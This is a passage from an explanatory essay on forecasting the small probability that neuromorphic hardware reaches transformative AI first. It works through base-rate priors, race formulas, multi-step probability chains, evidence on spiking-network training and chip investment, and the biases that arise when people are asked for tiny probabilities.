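Davidson also conceded that knowing about the failure so far may have pushed the choice of range too low. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* raised a more basic objection, that the "first trial" was not a clear-cut event and had no sensible probability, which made the method useless. Nobody can identify the first real attempt to build transformative AI on neuromorphic chips, but a first-year chance of 1/300 also means an even chance of success within 299 years, and people can argue about whether that is sensible without identifying a first attempt.

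The objection about constant chances is harder to dismiss, because technology usually improves. Davidson compared the method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. Those models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two.

The input and the output are also easy to confuse. Epoch AI's illustrated summary of the report (2022) gives the first-year chance as 4 percent, but that figure is the report's result for 2036. Using it as the first-year chance would raise the neuromorphic estimate from 2.9 to 14 percent.

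### The scenario as a race

The rule estimates whether neuromorphic hardware will produce transformative AI within ten years, but the scenario requires it to do so first.

Let *h* be the challenger's hazard rate, meaning its chance per year of arriving if nothing has arrived yet, and let *H* be the incumbent's. In any short period, their chances of arriving are in the ratio *h* to *H*. If one of them arrives in that period, the probability that it is the challenger is therefore

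> *h*/(*h* + *H*).

If the rates are constant, this is the same in every period, so it doesn't matter when the race ends, and the formula still holds when we condition on transformative AI arriving before 2100.

With illustrative rates of 0.4 percent a year for neuromorphic hardware and 20 percent for the incumbent, the probability that neuromorphic hardware reaches transformative AI first is 0.4/20.4, or 2.0 percent. If the incumbent's rate falls to 10 percent, that probability nearly doubles to 3.8 percent, even without any neuromorphic news. A forecaster who follows only the neuromorphic literature would miss this change.

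The 0.4 percent is close to what the earlier rule gives. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and 36 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/336, or 0.3 percent. The incumbent's rate has to come from a forecast that takes current AI into account, because the rule leaves out everything AI has achieved since 1956. Counting from that year, the rule gives AI in general 1/370, or 0.27 percent, which would make neuromorphic hardware the slight favorite, an absurd result.

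The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is one candidate. Its median answer was an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, which implies a rate of about 2.2 percent a year for all routes together if spread evenly over 74 years. If neuromorphic hardware accounts for 0.4 percentage points of that yearly rate, its share is about 18 percent, nine times the result with the illustrative rates.

That 18 percent is unreliable because a single distant deadline is a poor basis for a yearly rate. Two experts could both say 80 percent by 2100 while one expects AGI around 2030 and the other around 2070. The illustrative rate of 20 percent fits the first expert much better, since it implies about an 86 percent chance of arrival within ten years. A forecast with probabilities for several dates, especially in the next decade, would be more useful. The survey is also about AGI, and the economy might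 take years after AGI arrives to change as much as transformative AI requires.

### When the rates change

A constant rate is particularly doubtful for the challenger, neuromorphic hardware. Companies first have to develop the chips and build the factories, so its chance of winning might be zero for the next ten years and 0.4 percent a year after that. If the incumbent's chance is 20 percent a year, there is only a 14 percent chance that it has not won by the end of those ten years. The challenger's overall probability of winning then drops from 2.0 percent under a constant rate to 0.3 percent.

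Uncertainty about the incumbent, by contrast, raises the challenger's probability. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the incumbent's rate is 20 percent a year and a 20 percent chance that it has stalled, with a rate of 1 percent. The challenger wins 2.0 percent of the time in the first case and 29 percent in the second, or 7.3 percent overall. Putting the average rate of 16.2 percent into the formula would give only 2.4 percent, which is wrong because the two rates belong to separate possible futures. Conditioning on transformative AI arriving before 2100 lowers the 7.3 percent to 5.7 percent, because if the incumbent has stalled, often nothing arrives in time.

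Combining the ten-year delay with the possible stall gives 3.5 percent. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the scenario in which the incumbent stalls, which has only a 20 percent chance. The formula also assumes the two rates are independent, but they may be connected. For example, scarce electricity could slow the incumbent while making efficient chips more attractive.

The challenger's rate of 0.4 percent is probably too high, since even Davidson's central estimate for AGI by any route gives only 0.3 percent. Halving the challenger's rate to 0.2 percent lowers the combined result to 1.9 percent, so the running case starts at 2 percent. Slightly different assumptions would support 1 or 4 percent equally well.

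## Breaking the scenario into drivers and steps

The race formula combines everything neuromorphic hardware would need into one yearly rate, 0.2 or 0.4 percent, which is hard to argue for or against. People can argue more usefully about whether anyone will learn to train large spiking networks, or whether a company will pay for the factories. Forecasters therefore often break a scenario into steps and estimate each one.

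### Multiplying the steps

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. With three steps:

> P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule always holds, so any error in the result comes from the list of steps or the numbers. Here is a possible chain for the neuromorphic scenario, with illustrative numbers. Like the scenario's definition, it assumes that transformative AI arrives before 2100.

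| Step | Judged on its own | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers learn to train spiking networks that match the leading conventional models | 20% | 20% |
| Someone builds neuromorphic machines large enough to train such models | 40% | 60% |
| Companies pay for the factories and software | 40% | 70% |
| The machines need much less energy than conventional chips for the same work | 50% | 90% |
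| The incumbent approach is slow enough for neuromorphic hardware to get there first | 20% | 25% |
| **All five** | **0.32%** | **1.9%** |

The middle column treats the steps as independent, but a training method that works would give people a reason to build large machines and pay for factories. Companies that have spent billions on factories have probably already seen test machines save energy, so the fourth number rises to 90 percent. The last number rises a little because the other steps take years, and if they have all happened, the incumbent has probably been slower than expected.

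A forecaster can believe the numbers in both columns without contradiction. If a good training method has a 20 percent chance, and large neuromorphic machines have a 60 percent chance with one and a 35 percent chance without one, then the machines have a 40 percent chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40. But the scenario's probability is the product of the numbers in the right-hand column. Multiplying those in the left-hand column instead gives an answer almost six times too small.

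A practical way to estimate each conditional probability is to imagine that the earlier steps have already been reported in the news, then ask what else would probably be true in that world. The final probability is still sensitive to small changes in these estimates. Lowering each of the five by a tenth of its value, so that 60 percent becomes 54 percent, for example, cuts the product by 41 percent.

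### A chain of ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied this method to AI as a whole. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4 percent.

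| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
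| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1 percent, and the five possible derailments remove a little over 60 percent of that.

The paper gave an argument for each number. It assumed one depression every 200 years, or about a 10 percent chance in 20 years, and an even chance that a depression would delay AGI past the deadline. For the $25 step, it estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and put an 80 percent chance on AGI needing within a factor of 10,000 of that amount. It also judged that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. Combining the two uncertainties gave the step a probability of 16 percent.

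The authors themselves wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds," and asked whether they had ignored parallel paths or used unconditional probabilities. They thought they had done neither, because their steps didn't depend on a particular algorithm and several of their conditional probabilities differed from the unconditional ones. For example, they expected people in a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also expected a higher risk of war and regulation.

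The paper still drew strong criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. One critic asked what the 60 percent for algorithms meant. If the algorithms may use any amount of time and computing power, people might already have had them in 2023. If they have to be affordable, the next two steps count some of the same difficulty again. The authors replied that they meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. This clarifies the step but strengthens the complaint, because "realistic time" overlaps with fast learning and "realistic computing" with the $25 limit. Someone who defines the first step this way should give the next two much higher probabilities.

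The critic also doubted that slow learning was a serious obstacle, since developers can run thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel. The authors agreed with most of this and said they were open to a higher number, but they thought real-world practice would remain a bottleneck, as it had been for self-driving cars. They added that the step depends heavily on timing, since algorithms that arrive in 2038 would leave only about four years for training.

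Timing also affects how much the derailments matter. If the technical work is finished in 2033, a depression in 2036 can't stop it, and a war in 2030 leaves more than a decade for recovery. Later derailments matter least when the early steps succeed soon. A forecaster who gives each derailment a single percentage can account for this only by considering *when* the earlier steps succeed, as well as whether they do.

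A third objection was that success in one area can make up for weakness in another. If five independent quantities vary symmetrically, each has an even chance of being above average, and so does their sum, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32. In the same way, an unusually efficient algorithm could make cheap chips unnecessary. The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, but that answers a different objection. Their $25 step does allow for this kind of trade, as the critic later acknowledged, because it compares the software's needs with hardware progress, but the chain as a whole still requires success at every step.

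Some of the inputs look too pessimistic in 2026, above all the $25 step. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom for running models. A rack of 128 can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second, roughly a sixtieth of the paper's lower figure for one brain. Yet models that run on hardware of about this size already do skilled engineering work, including some of the design work on Jalapeño itself. This favors the lower end of the paper's distribution, though it doesn't refute a distribution that extends 10,000-fold in both directions.

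The authors also doubted that AI would rapidly speed up hardware progress, but OpenAI, with AI's help, got its Jalapeño chip to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Their 46 percent estimate for chips and electricity has held up better. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* (2026), OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says that the limit on computing is how much power the company can get into data centers.

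As an illustration, raising the probabilities of the first three steps to 90, 80 and 50 percent and leaving the other seven unchanged gives 3.7 percent, nine times the published figure. That is still well below the judges' range, so anyone who believes 20 or 30 percent has to disagree with the structure of the chain or with many of the remaining numbers.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of such estimates often speak of the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and treats the tiny product as a finding, even though almost any scenario can seem nearly impossible when split into enough steps.

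Splitting a scenario into more steps can make its estimated probability too low, partly because people are reluctant to give any step 95 or 98 percent. Suppose a forecaster splits a step with a 50 percent chance into five smaller ones. The smaller steps need to average about 87 percent each to give the same answer. A forecaster who considers each one "likely" and writes 70 percent ends up with 17 percent. Forecasters can test a chain by splitting a step and then merging it again. If the answer changes a lot, the estimate depends on how finely they divided the problem.

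Another test is to apply the method to past successes. In 2005, a forecast that deep learning on graphics chips would become the dominant approach to AI might have required four steps: chip makers would open their products to general programming, someone would collect a huge set of labelled images, deep networks would become trainable, and researchers would abandon methods that worked. Multiplying a 30 percent chance for each step would have given 0.8 percent. One success chosen with hindsight doesn't show that 0.8 percent was wrong. But if a method gives less than 1 percent to most of the large changes that later happened, its numbers are too low.

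Still, a low product isn't a fallacy if every step is necessary, each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and the forecaster counts no difficulty twice and includes the probability of other routes to the same result. A critic who thinks a chain is unfair should be able to say which condition it violates. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the overlap between the first three steps is a better objection than the fact that there are ten steps.

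A forecaster can also compare the product with an estimate that doesn't use steps. Davidson's priors gave 8 percent for AGI by 2036, twenty times what the ten-step chain gives for a date seven years later. Some of the difference is justified, because the contest defined AGI demandingly and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to require deployment at scale. But a gap that large is a good reason to recheck the chain. The neuromorphic chain, at 1.9 percent, is close to the estimate from the race.

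### What makes a driver a reason

A driver is a condition, such as scarce electricity, that makes the scenario more or less likely. Unlike a step, it isn't necessary for the scenario to happen. Reports often list drivers beside a probability without explaining how they affect it, so the list adds nothing to the estimate.

To justify a number, a driver should be observable, so that people can later agree whether it was present. It also needs its own probability, and the scenario has to have a different probability with it than without it. The connection is

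> P(scenario) = P(driver) × P(scenario with driver) + P(no driver) × P(scenario without driver).

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an electricity shortage holds back the largest AI developers for several years. If the neuromorphic scenario has a 3 percent probability with the shortage and 1.6 percent without it, its total probability is 2.0 percent. The equation also limits how much a driver can raise the scenario's probability. With a total of 2 percent and a 30 percent chance of the driver, the scenario's probability can't exceed 6.7 percent even when the driver is present. Someone who thinks a shortage would make neuromorphic hardware the most likely route to transformative AI has to raise the total or consider the shortage very unlikely.

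Many popular arguments fail this test. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that efficient intelligence is physically possible. But this is true whether or not the scenario is coming, and it was already true when the forecaster chose the starting number. News of a record can be just as uninformative. The Indian Express' *How Chinese researchers just mapped human brain 478 times faster* reports that a chip combining memory and computation beat Nvidia's A100 GPU by a factor of 50 to 478 at reconstructing the folded surface of the brain, for uses such as surgery. Such a chip could succeed in hospitals without affecting how companies train large models. Details like these can make the scenario feel more probable by making it more vivid, but they should hardly change the estimate.

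### Training spiking networks

The first step in the neuromorphic chain is also its strongest driver. If that step succeeds, the scenario has a 9.5 percent chance, based on the conditional probabilities of the other four steps.

Researchers mostly train spiking networks either with a "surrogate gradient," which replaces the all-or-nothing spike with a smooth curve when calculating corrections to the network, or by training an ordinary network and converting it into a spiking one. In *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks*, Balaji, Madireddy and Balaprakash (2025) say that surrogate training is inefficient and slow for large models, and that conversion tends to need many time steps to perform well. They combined the methods by converting part of a trained model and fine-tuning its spike-based attention, the part that relates words to one another. They tested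 this on three versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Conversion has since worked on newer models. *SpikingBrain2.0* converted Qwen3-4B, a conventional model with about 4 billion parameters, into a 5-billion-parameter hybrid that kept more than 95 percent of the original's average score on general benchmarks. Converting the language model and a version that handles images took fewer than 7,000 GPU hours in total. Encoding the model's activity as spikes lowered performance by only another 0.7 percent. However, the reported power savings of 46 to 48 percent come from a simulation of neuromorphic hardware, and the model got most of its abilities from conventional training on ordinary chips. A transformative system made this way would therefore fall outside the scenario.

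Training from scratch is more relevant. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, provide the first measurement of how such training improves with scale when each computing budget is divided as well as possible between model size and data. At each of several budgets, they trained models of different sizes and found the size with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The best model size grew roughly as the 0.56 power of the budget. For ordinary transformers the exponent is about 0.50, so the same approach to dividing a budget should work for both.

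They also trained two kinds of conventional model for comparison, a transformer and a non-spiking version of RWKV, the network design on which they had built their spiking model. This let them separate the effect of the spikes from that of the design.

| Computing budget (operations) | Transformer loss | Extra loss from the RWKV design | Extra loss from spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 0.168 | 0.338 |
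| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 0.166 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

The gap in loss between spiking and conventional models shrinks by about 0.075 for every tenfold increase in computing. If that decline stayed linear, the gap would disappear at around 10²² operations. If the gap instead shrank by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase, about a fifth of the last measured gap would remain at 10²⁵. The data cover too small a range to choose between these curves. Saunders and colleagues trained one larger spiking model, with 10²⁰ operations, and its loss of 2.76 was close to the 2.74 they had predicted. But they report no conventional model trained with that much computing, so the run doesn't show whether the gap kept shrinking.

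The gap matters more when converted into computing. At the largest budget in the table, the spiking model had a loss of 3.061. Interpolating between the transformer results suggests that a transformer reaches the same loss with about a fourteenth of the computing. To use less energy than a transformer at this scale, neuromorphic hardware would therefore have to use less than a fourteenth as much energy per operation. Skipping the silent units would save less than a factor of three, because up to about 36 percent of the units were firing. The rest of the saving would have to come from operations that use less energy and from moving less data.

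One step can also make up for another here. If the hardware were 100 times more efficient, spiking networks wouldn't have to perform as well as conventional ones with the same amount of computing. The first step should therefore be "match the leading models at an affordable cost," and the forecaster shouldn't lower the probability again for the same inefficiency in the fourth step.

This evidence supports a probability well above zero for the first step, but not close to 50 percent, because nobody has yet shown competitive training from scratch at a large scale, let alone on neuromorphic chips. The illustrative 20 percent seems reasonable, perhaps a little generous.

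### Machines and money

Neuromorphic machines have grown quickly. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. Zhejiang University has since built Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons on 960 chips and typically uses about 2,000 watts.

Neuron counts exaggerate the progress. A neural network's learned weights are in its connections, and each Darwin chip supports a little over 100 million connections, or roughly 100 billion across the whole machine. Measured by connections, Darwin Monkey is no larger than Hala Point. The university says that the machine runs a brain-inspired version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek, but running a model is much easier than training one. Darwin Monkey shows that large neuromorphic systems are possible,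 so it supports the second step more than the first.

Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture that might be neuromorphic. At the illustrative rate of 20 percent a year, the chance that the incumbent hasn't reached transformative AI falls from 14 percent after 10 years to 5 percent after 15. The plan is good news for neuromorphic computing, but it is slow enough that it adds little to the probability that neuromorphic computing reaches transformative AI first.

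The German company Sparxity, until recently called SpiNNcloud, sells machines based on the SpiNNaker2 chip. Its new system at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre has 656,640 processing cores (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*), or 4,320 chips at 152 cores each. The company has produced more than 70,000 chips in all, deployed 12 racks and raised $90 million (Sparxity, 2026).

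Sparxity now calls its approach "sparse-native" instead of neuromorphic, and said in its announcement of the Jülich system (2026) that its next generation of hardware will focus fully on AI inference. Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems and Sparxity strengthen Europe’s sovereign AI infrastructure with energy-efficient computing technology* (2026) describes a letter of intent to put the new chips in data centers, with a first deployment planned for 2028. These plans make it more likely that the hardware will contribute materially to transformative AI. They affect the running scenario less, because inference hardware doesn't solve the training problem.

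The largest recent investment is in Unconventional AI, an American company that raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. It wants to make AI chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient by borrowing ideas from biology, according to CNA's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. In its design, simple elements influence one another until they settle on a result, without a program prescribing each step. The technology uses analog circuits that nobody has yet deployed commercially, according to Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality*. The design may not count as neuromorphic under the definition here, which requires the hardware to be active only when signals arrive.

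Public money is available too, though on a smaller scale. IO+'s *Brain-inspired computing gets €30M Dutch boost* (2026) describes a ten-year Dutch project that aims to make some systems up to 10,000 times more efficient. The project's planned demonstrations cover areas such as robotics and health monitoring, not training large models.

These sums would have been remarkable for neuromorphic computing a few years ago, but Nvidia's deal for the inference technology of its rival Groq cost $20 billion, over 40 times what Unconventional AI raised. The third step needs investment on that larger scale, which will probably come only after someone has demonstrated competitive training. Funding therefore has a probability of 40 percent on its own but 70 percent if the earlier steps have happened.

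### Electricity and better conventional chips

People mention scarce electricity more often than any other driver. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. It also named grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth.

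Some of these limits would also affect neuromorphic hardware. For example, Zhejiang University's latest server design puts 64 chips on one wafer with the same kind of advanced packaging that AI accelerators use. If packaging is scarce, makers of a new type of chip have to compete for it with customers who already place huge orders.

When power is scarce, every efficient chip becomes more valuable, including the incumbent's. Ho says OpenAI developed Jalapeño mainly for efficiency, and Tom's Hardware reports OpenAI's claim that the chip delivers more performance per watt than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Velaura AI's chips are supposed to cut AI's power use by a factor of two to four (Dina, 2026, *Velaura AI raises $110mn for low-power AI chips*). Optical chips are competing to meet the same demand. Verdict's *Neurophos raises $110m in Series A for exaflop-scale photonic AI chips* describes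 a company that wants to replace GPUs in data centers with processors that compute with light.

The incumbent can also adopt the best neuromorphic ideas. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack keeps a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, which avoids most transfers from separate memory chips. Tom's Hardware's other *Hot Chips 2026* report (2026) describes a test in which the rack produced 3,431 tokens, or pieces of text, per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. The next-fastest public service produced 870, although it was serving many customers while the Nvidia system handled one request at a time. Each chip holds only about half a gigabyte, so even this fairly small model needs around 62 of them. The rack isn't neuromorphic, because it follows a fixed schedule, clock cycle by clock cycle. But if designs like this spread, keeping memory next to computation will become an ordinary feature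 of the incumbent approach.

An energy shortage seems to justify less than doubling the chances of neuromorphic chips, as in the illustration with 3 and 1.6 percent, after allowing for better conventional chips and other challengers. A forecaster who counted only the shortage's benefits for neuromorphic chips might multiply their chances by ten. The effect would be larger if the shortage lasted many years and conventional chips stopped becoming more efficient, but the recent evidence supports only the shortage itself.

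### AI that speeds up both sides

AI systems that help with research could shorten every part of the race. When Unconventional AI raised its money, it expected to need three years for research and five years to reach a product, according to CNA. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, now says AI tools have made the work much faster than expected. The company finished its first test chip and most of a second in less than a year. But the incumbent gets the same kind of help, as OpenAI's nine-month development of Jalapeño shows.

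If AI doubles the yearly rates of both sides, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent for neuromorphic hardware and from 20 to 40 percent for the incumbent, the race formula still gives 2.0 percent.

This changes when neuromorphic hardware first needs time to build factories. With a ten-year delay, the original rates gave it a 0.3 percent chance. If AI doubles both rates but the factories still take ten years, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent. It returns to 0.3 percent only if AI also halves the delay. Designing chips and training methods on a computer is probably easier to speed up than building and equipping a factory, so faster AI research may well lower neuromorphic hardware's chance.

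Faster AI research may not be purely bad for the scenario, because AI could discover something that helps only neuromorphic hardware, such as a much better way to train spiking networks. The incumbent approach has had far more research, so neuromorphic computing may have more easy improvements left. But this possibility would justify a higher probability only if training results supported it.

### Adding the other routes

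Multiplying gives the probability of one route, and the scenario may have others. Leaving them out makes the estimate too low, even if every number in the chain is right. If two routes can't both happen, the forecaster adds their probabilities. Otherwise the forecaster also subtracts the probability that both happen, to avoid counting it twice.

The chain above assumes that neuromorphic hardware needs spiking networks, but Sparxity's change of direction suggests that it may not. Some ordinary networks consist of many small parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. GPUs work best when performing the same operation on large blocks of data, which limits how finely designers can divide such a network. An event-driven chip that activates only the necessary parts might eventually train very sparse networks more cheaply than GPUs could, without using spikes.

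We can keep this route separate by counting it only if spiking networks fail, which has an 80 percent chance. Suppose there is then a 10 percent chance that event-driven chips can train very sparse networks competitively and, if they can, a 3 percent chance that everything else follows. The 3 percent is lower than the 9.5 percent for spiking networks because GPU makers could more easily adapt their products to sparse networks. This route adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.24 percent, which brings the total to about 2.1 percent.

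The estimate for the running case therefore stays at 2 percent. The chain's agreement with the race isn't strong confirmation, because anyone who knows the target can find five plausible percentages that produce it. The chain is more useful for showing where new evidence would matter. Evidence that spiking networks can match the leading models at an affordable cost would raise the estimate to 9.5 percent, while firm evidence that they can't would lower it to 0.3 percent.

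## Collecting judgments from people and AI systems

So far one forecaster has chosen all the numbers for the race and the chain. Other people might spot a mistake, but with probabilities this small, their answers depend heavily on how the forecaster asks.

### Two percent or 1 in 30 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median answer of 2 percent for extinction by AI before 2100.

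*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes a follow-up with the same people. The institute showed them about ten events of known probability and had them answer again by filling in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction by AI fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

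The format and the examples changed together, so this survey can't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the institute later removed the least likely ones, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thinks these respondents may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, compared response scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000" in three studies. The scale strongly affected the size of people's estimates, even when they could see the probabilities of other risks. Seeing these probabilities reduced gross overestimates of rare events but didn't make a person's answers more consistent across scales.

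Asking for probabilities as percentages can push people's answers up. Most percentages in daily life are between 5 and 95, and someone who thinks an event is possible but extremely unlikely may write "1 percent" without meaning 1 in 100. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who took the optimistic side on extinction by AI but still put the chance at about 15 percent.

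As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tested whether experts would show the same effect, according to Karger. In an online discussion of the survey, one reader wondered whether the median expert might have said 1 in 50,000 if the tournament had used the other format. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already thought about the topic and superforecasters are fluent with probabilities. The reader agreed but said that even a much smaller effect could still change the experts' estimate a thousandfold.

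A study of avalanche forecasts gives a reason not to rely on expertise alone. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), Ebert, Miller and colleagues asked users of Scottish forecasts how likely a person crossing a slope was to trigger an avalanche. Some users answered with a percentage, others with a number of avalanches per 100 slopes or per 100 days. At the lowest danger level, the answers differed significantly between formats. Professional forecasters and users both tended to overestimate the probability and to underestimate how steeply it rises from one danger level to the next. The users' answer scale also allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 100. On such a scale, someone who gives the neuromorphic scenario a probability of 0.2 percent would have to enter either 0, which means impossible, or 1, which is five times too high.

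The Forecasting Research Institute has since worked on better ways to ask people for tiny probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) describes its plans to test whether top forecasters can judge such probabilities without contradicting themselves, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. A year later, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on these methods. Some had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that this result was based on a few hundred people and might not hold up.

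Karger also tried one method on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved her estimate by raising it at least fourteenfold, so comparisons don't always push people toward tiny numbers. Whether they help on average is still unknown.

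### Why a good explanation raises the number

Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, but people often judge the detailed version to be more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, at a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their typical estimate was 0.14 percent. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their typical estimate was 0.47 percent, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

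Similarly, someone who hears that scarce electricity will force AI companies to adopt brain-inspired chips may give this a higher probability than neuromorphic success for any reason. A forecaster may therefore arrive at too low a probability by multiplying the probabilities of the five steps in the neuromorphic chain, or too high a probability by reading the steps as a story and then picking a number.

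Explaining or imagining how something might happen also generally makes people more confident that it will, according to experiments the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler's account is that people must temporarily treat the outcome as true in order to explain it, and they then interpret the evidence from that point of view. Someone who has just spent a week working out how neuromorphic hardware could lead to transformative AI may therefore give that route too high a probability. Explaining an alternative outcome weakens the effect.

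In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting experts' political forecasts, describes exercises in which experts thought through different futures for countries such as Canada. As they filled in the details, more of the futures seemed likely to them, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Experts who thought flexibly and considered many perspectives were otherwise the better forecasters, but they were more susceptible to this error than experts with one big idea, probably because they were better at imagining how each future could come about.

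Making the total equal 100 percent again is only a partial cure. Suppose a forecaster would give neuromorphic hardware 2 percent and everything else 98 percent, but a vivid explanation raises the first number to 8. The total is now 106 percent, and scaling everything down in proportion leaves neuromorphic hardware at 7.5 percent. This correction works well only if every row has had an equally good explanation. (Splitting or merging rows can also change the total.)

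A table with a "key drivers" column has this problem if the column lists only reasons each scenario might happen and some rows have better lists than others. Shortening the list may not help much. *The narrative bias revisited* found that stories about individual cases influenced how likely people thought an event was, and that adding more stories made no difference if the share of stories reporting the event stayed the same. This suggests a forecaster should match reasons for a scenario with reasons against it. It is also better to record a first probability before writing the drivers. If the number then rises from 1 to 3 percent, the forecaster should be able to name a driver that makes the scenario's odds three times as high. A more direct test is to show the table to two groups, one with the drivers column and one without, and compare their answers.

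### A procedure for a panel

A panel on the neuromorphic question could work like this:

1. Everyone reads the definition and privately writes down a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. They don't see the published range of 1–3 percent or anyone else's answer.
2. They compare their best guess with events of known frequency, such as a run of heads with a fair coin.
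3. They answer again in the form "1 in X". If someone has written both "2 percent" and "1 in 5,000", they have to decide which they mean.
4. The group discusses the reasons for the highest and lowest answers, and each member also explains how the incumbent approach could win.
5. Everyone privately gives a second estimate.
6. The organizer combines the second estimates with a rule chosen before anyone answered.

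Runs of heads make a convenient scale because the probabilities are exact and nobody has strong feelings about them.

| Heads in a row | Percent | 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 128 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |

The published range lies roughly between the chances of getting five and seven heads in a row. The scale continues far below that range because some people will choose the lowest option, whatever it is. A panelist who wrote both 2 percent and 1 in 5,000 can imagine two tickets with the same prize, one for neuromorphic hardware and one for ten heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who prefers the neuromorphic ticket must think its chance is higher than that, so they can't mean 1 in 5,000.

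Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100", and then narrowing the range. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply. If a panelist gives neuromorphic hardware 2 percent and all challengers together 2.5 percent, the organizer can ask whether they believe neuromorphic hardware accounts for four-fifths of the challengers' chances.

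The organizer should use the same denominator for all the answers when reporting them back to the group. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends considering frequencies for probabilities below 1 percent but warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because readers may mistake the larger number for the larger risk. "20 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 50" and "1 in 1,000".

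### What the procedure can and can't fix

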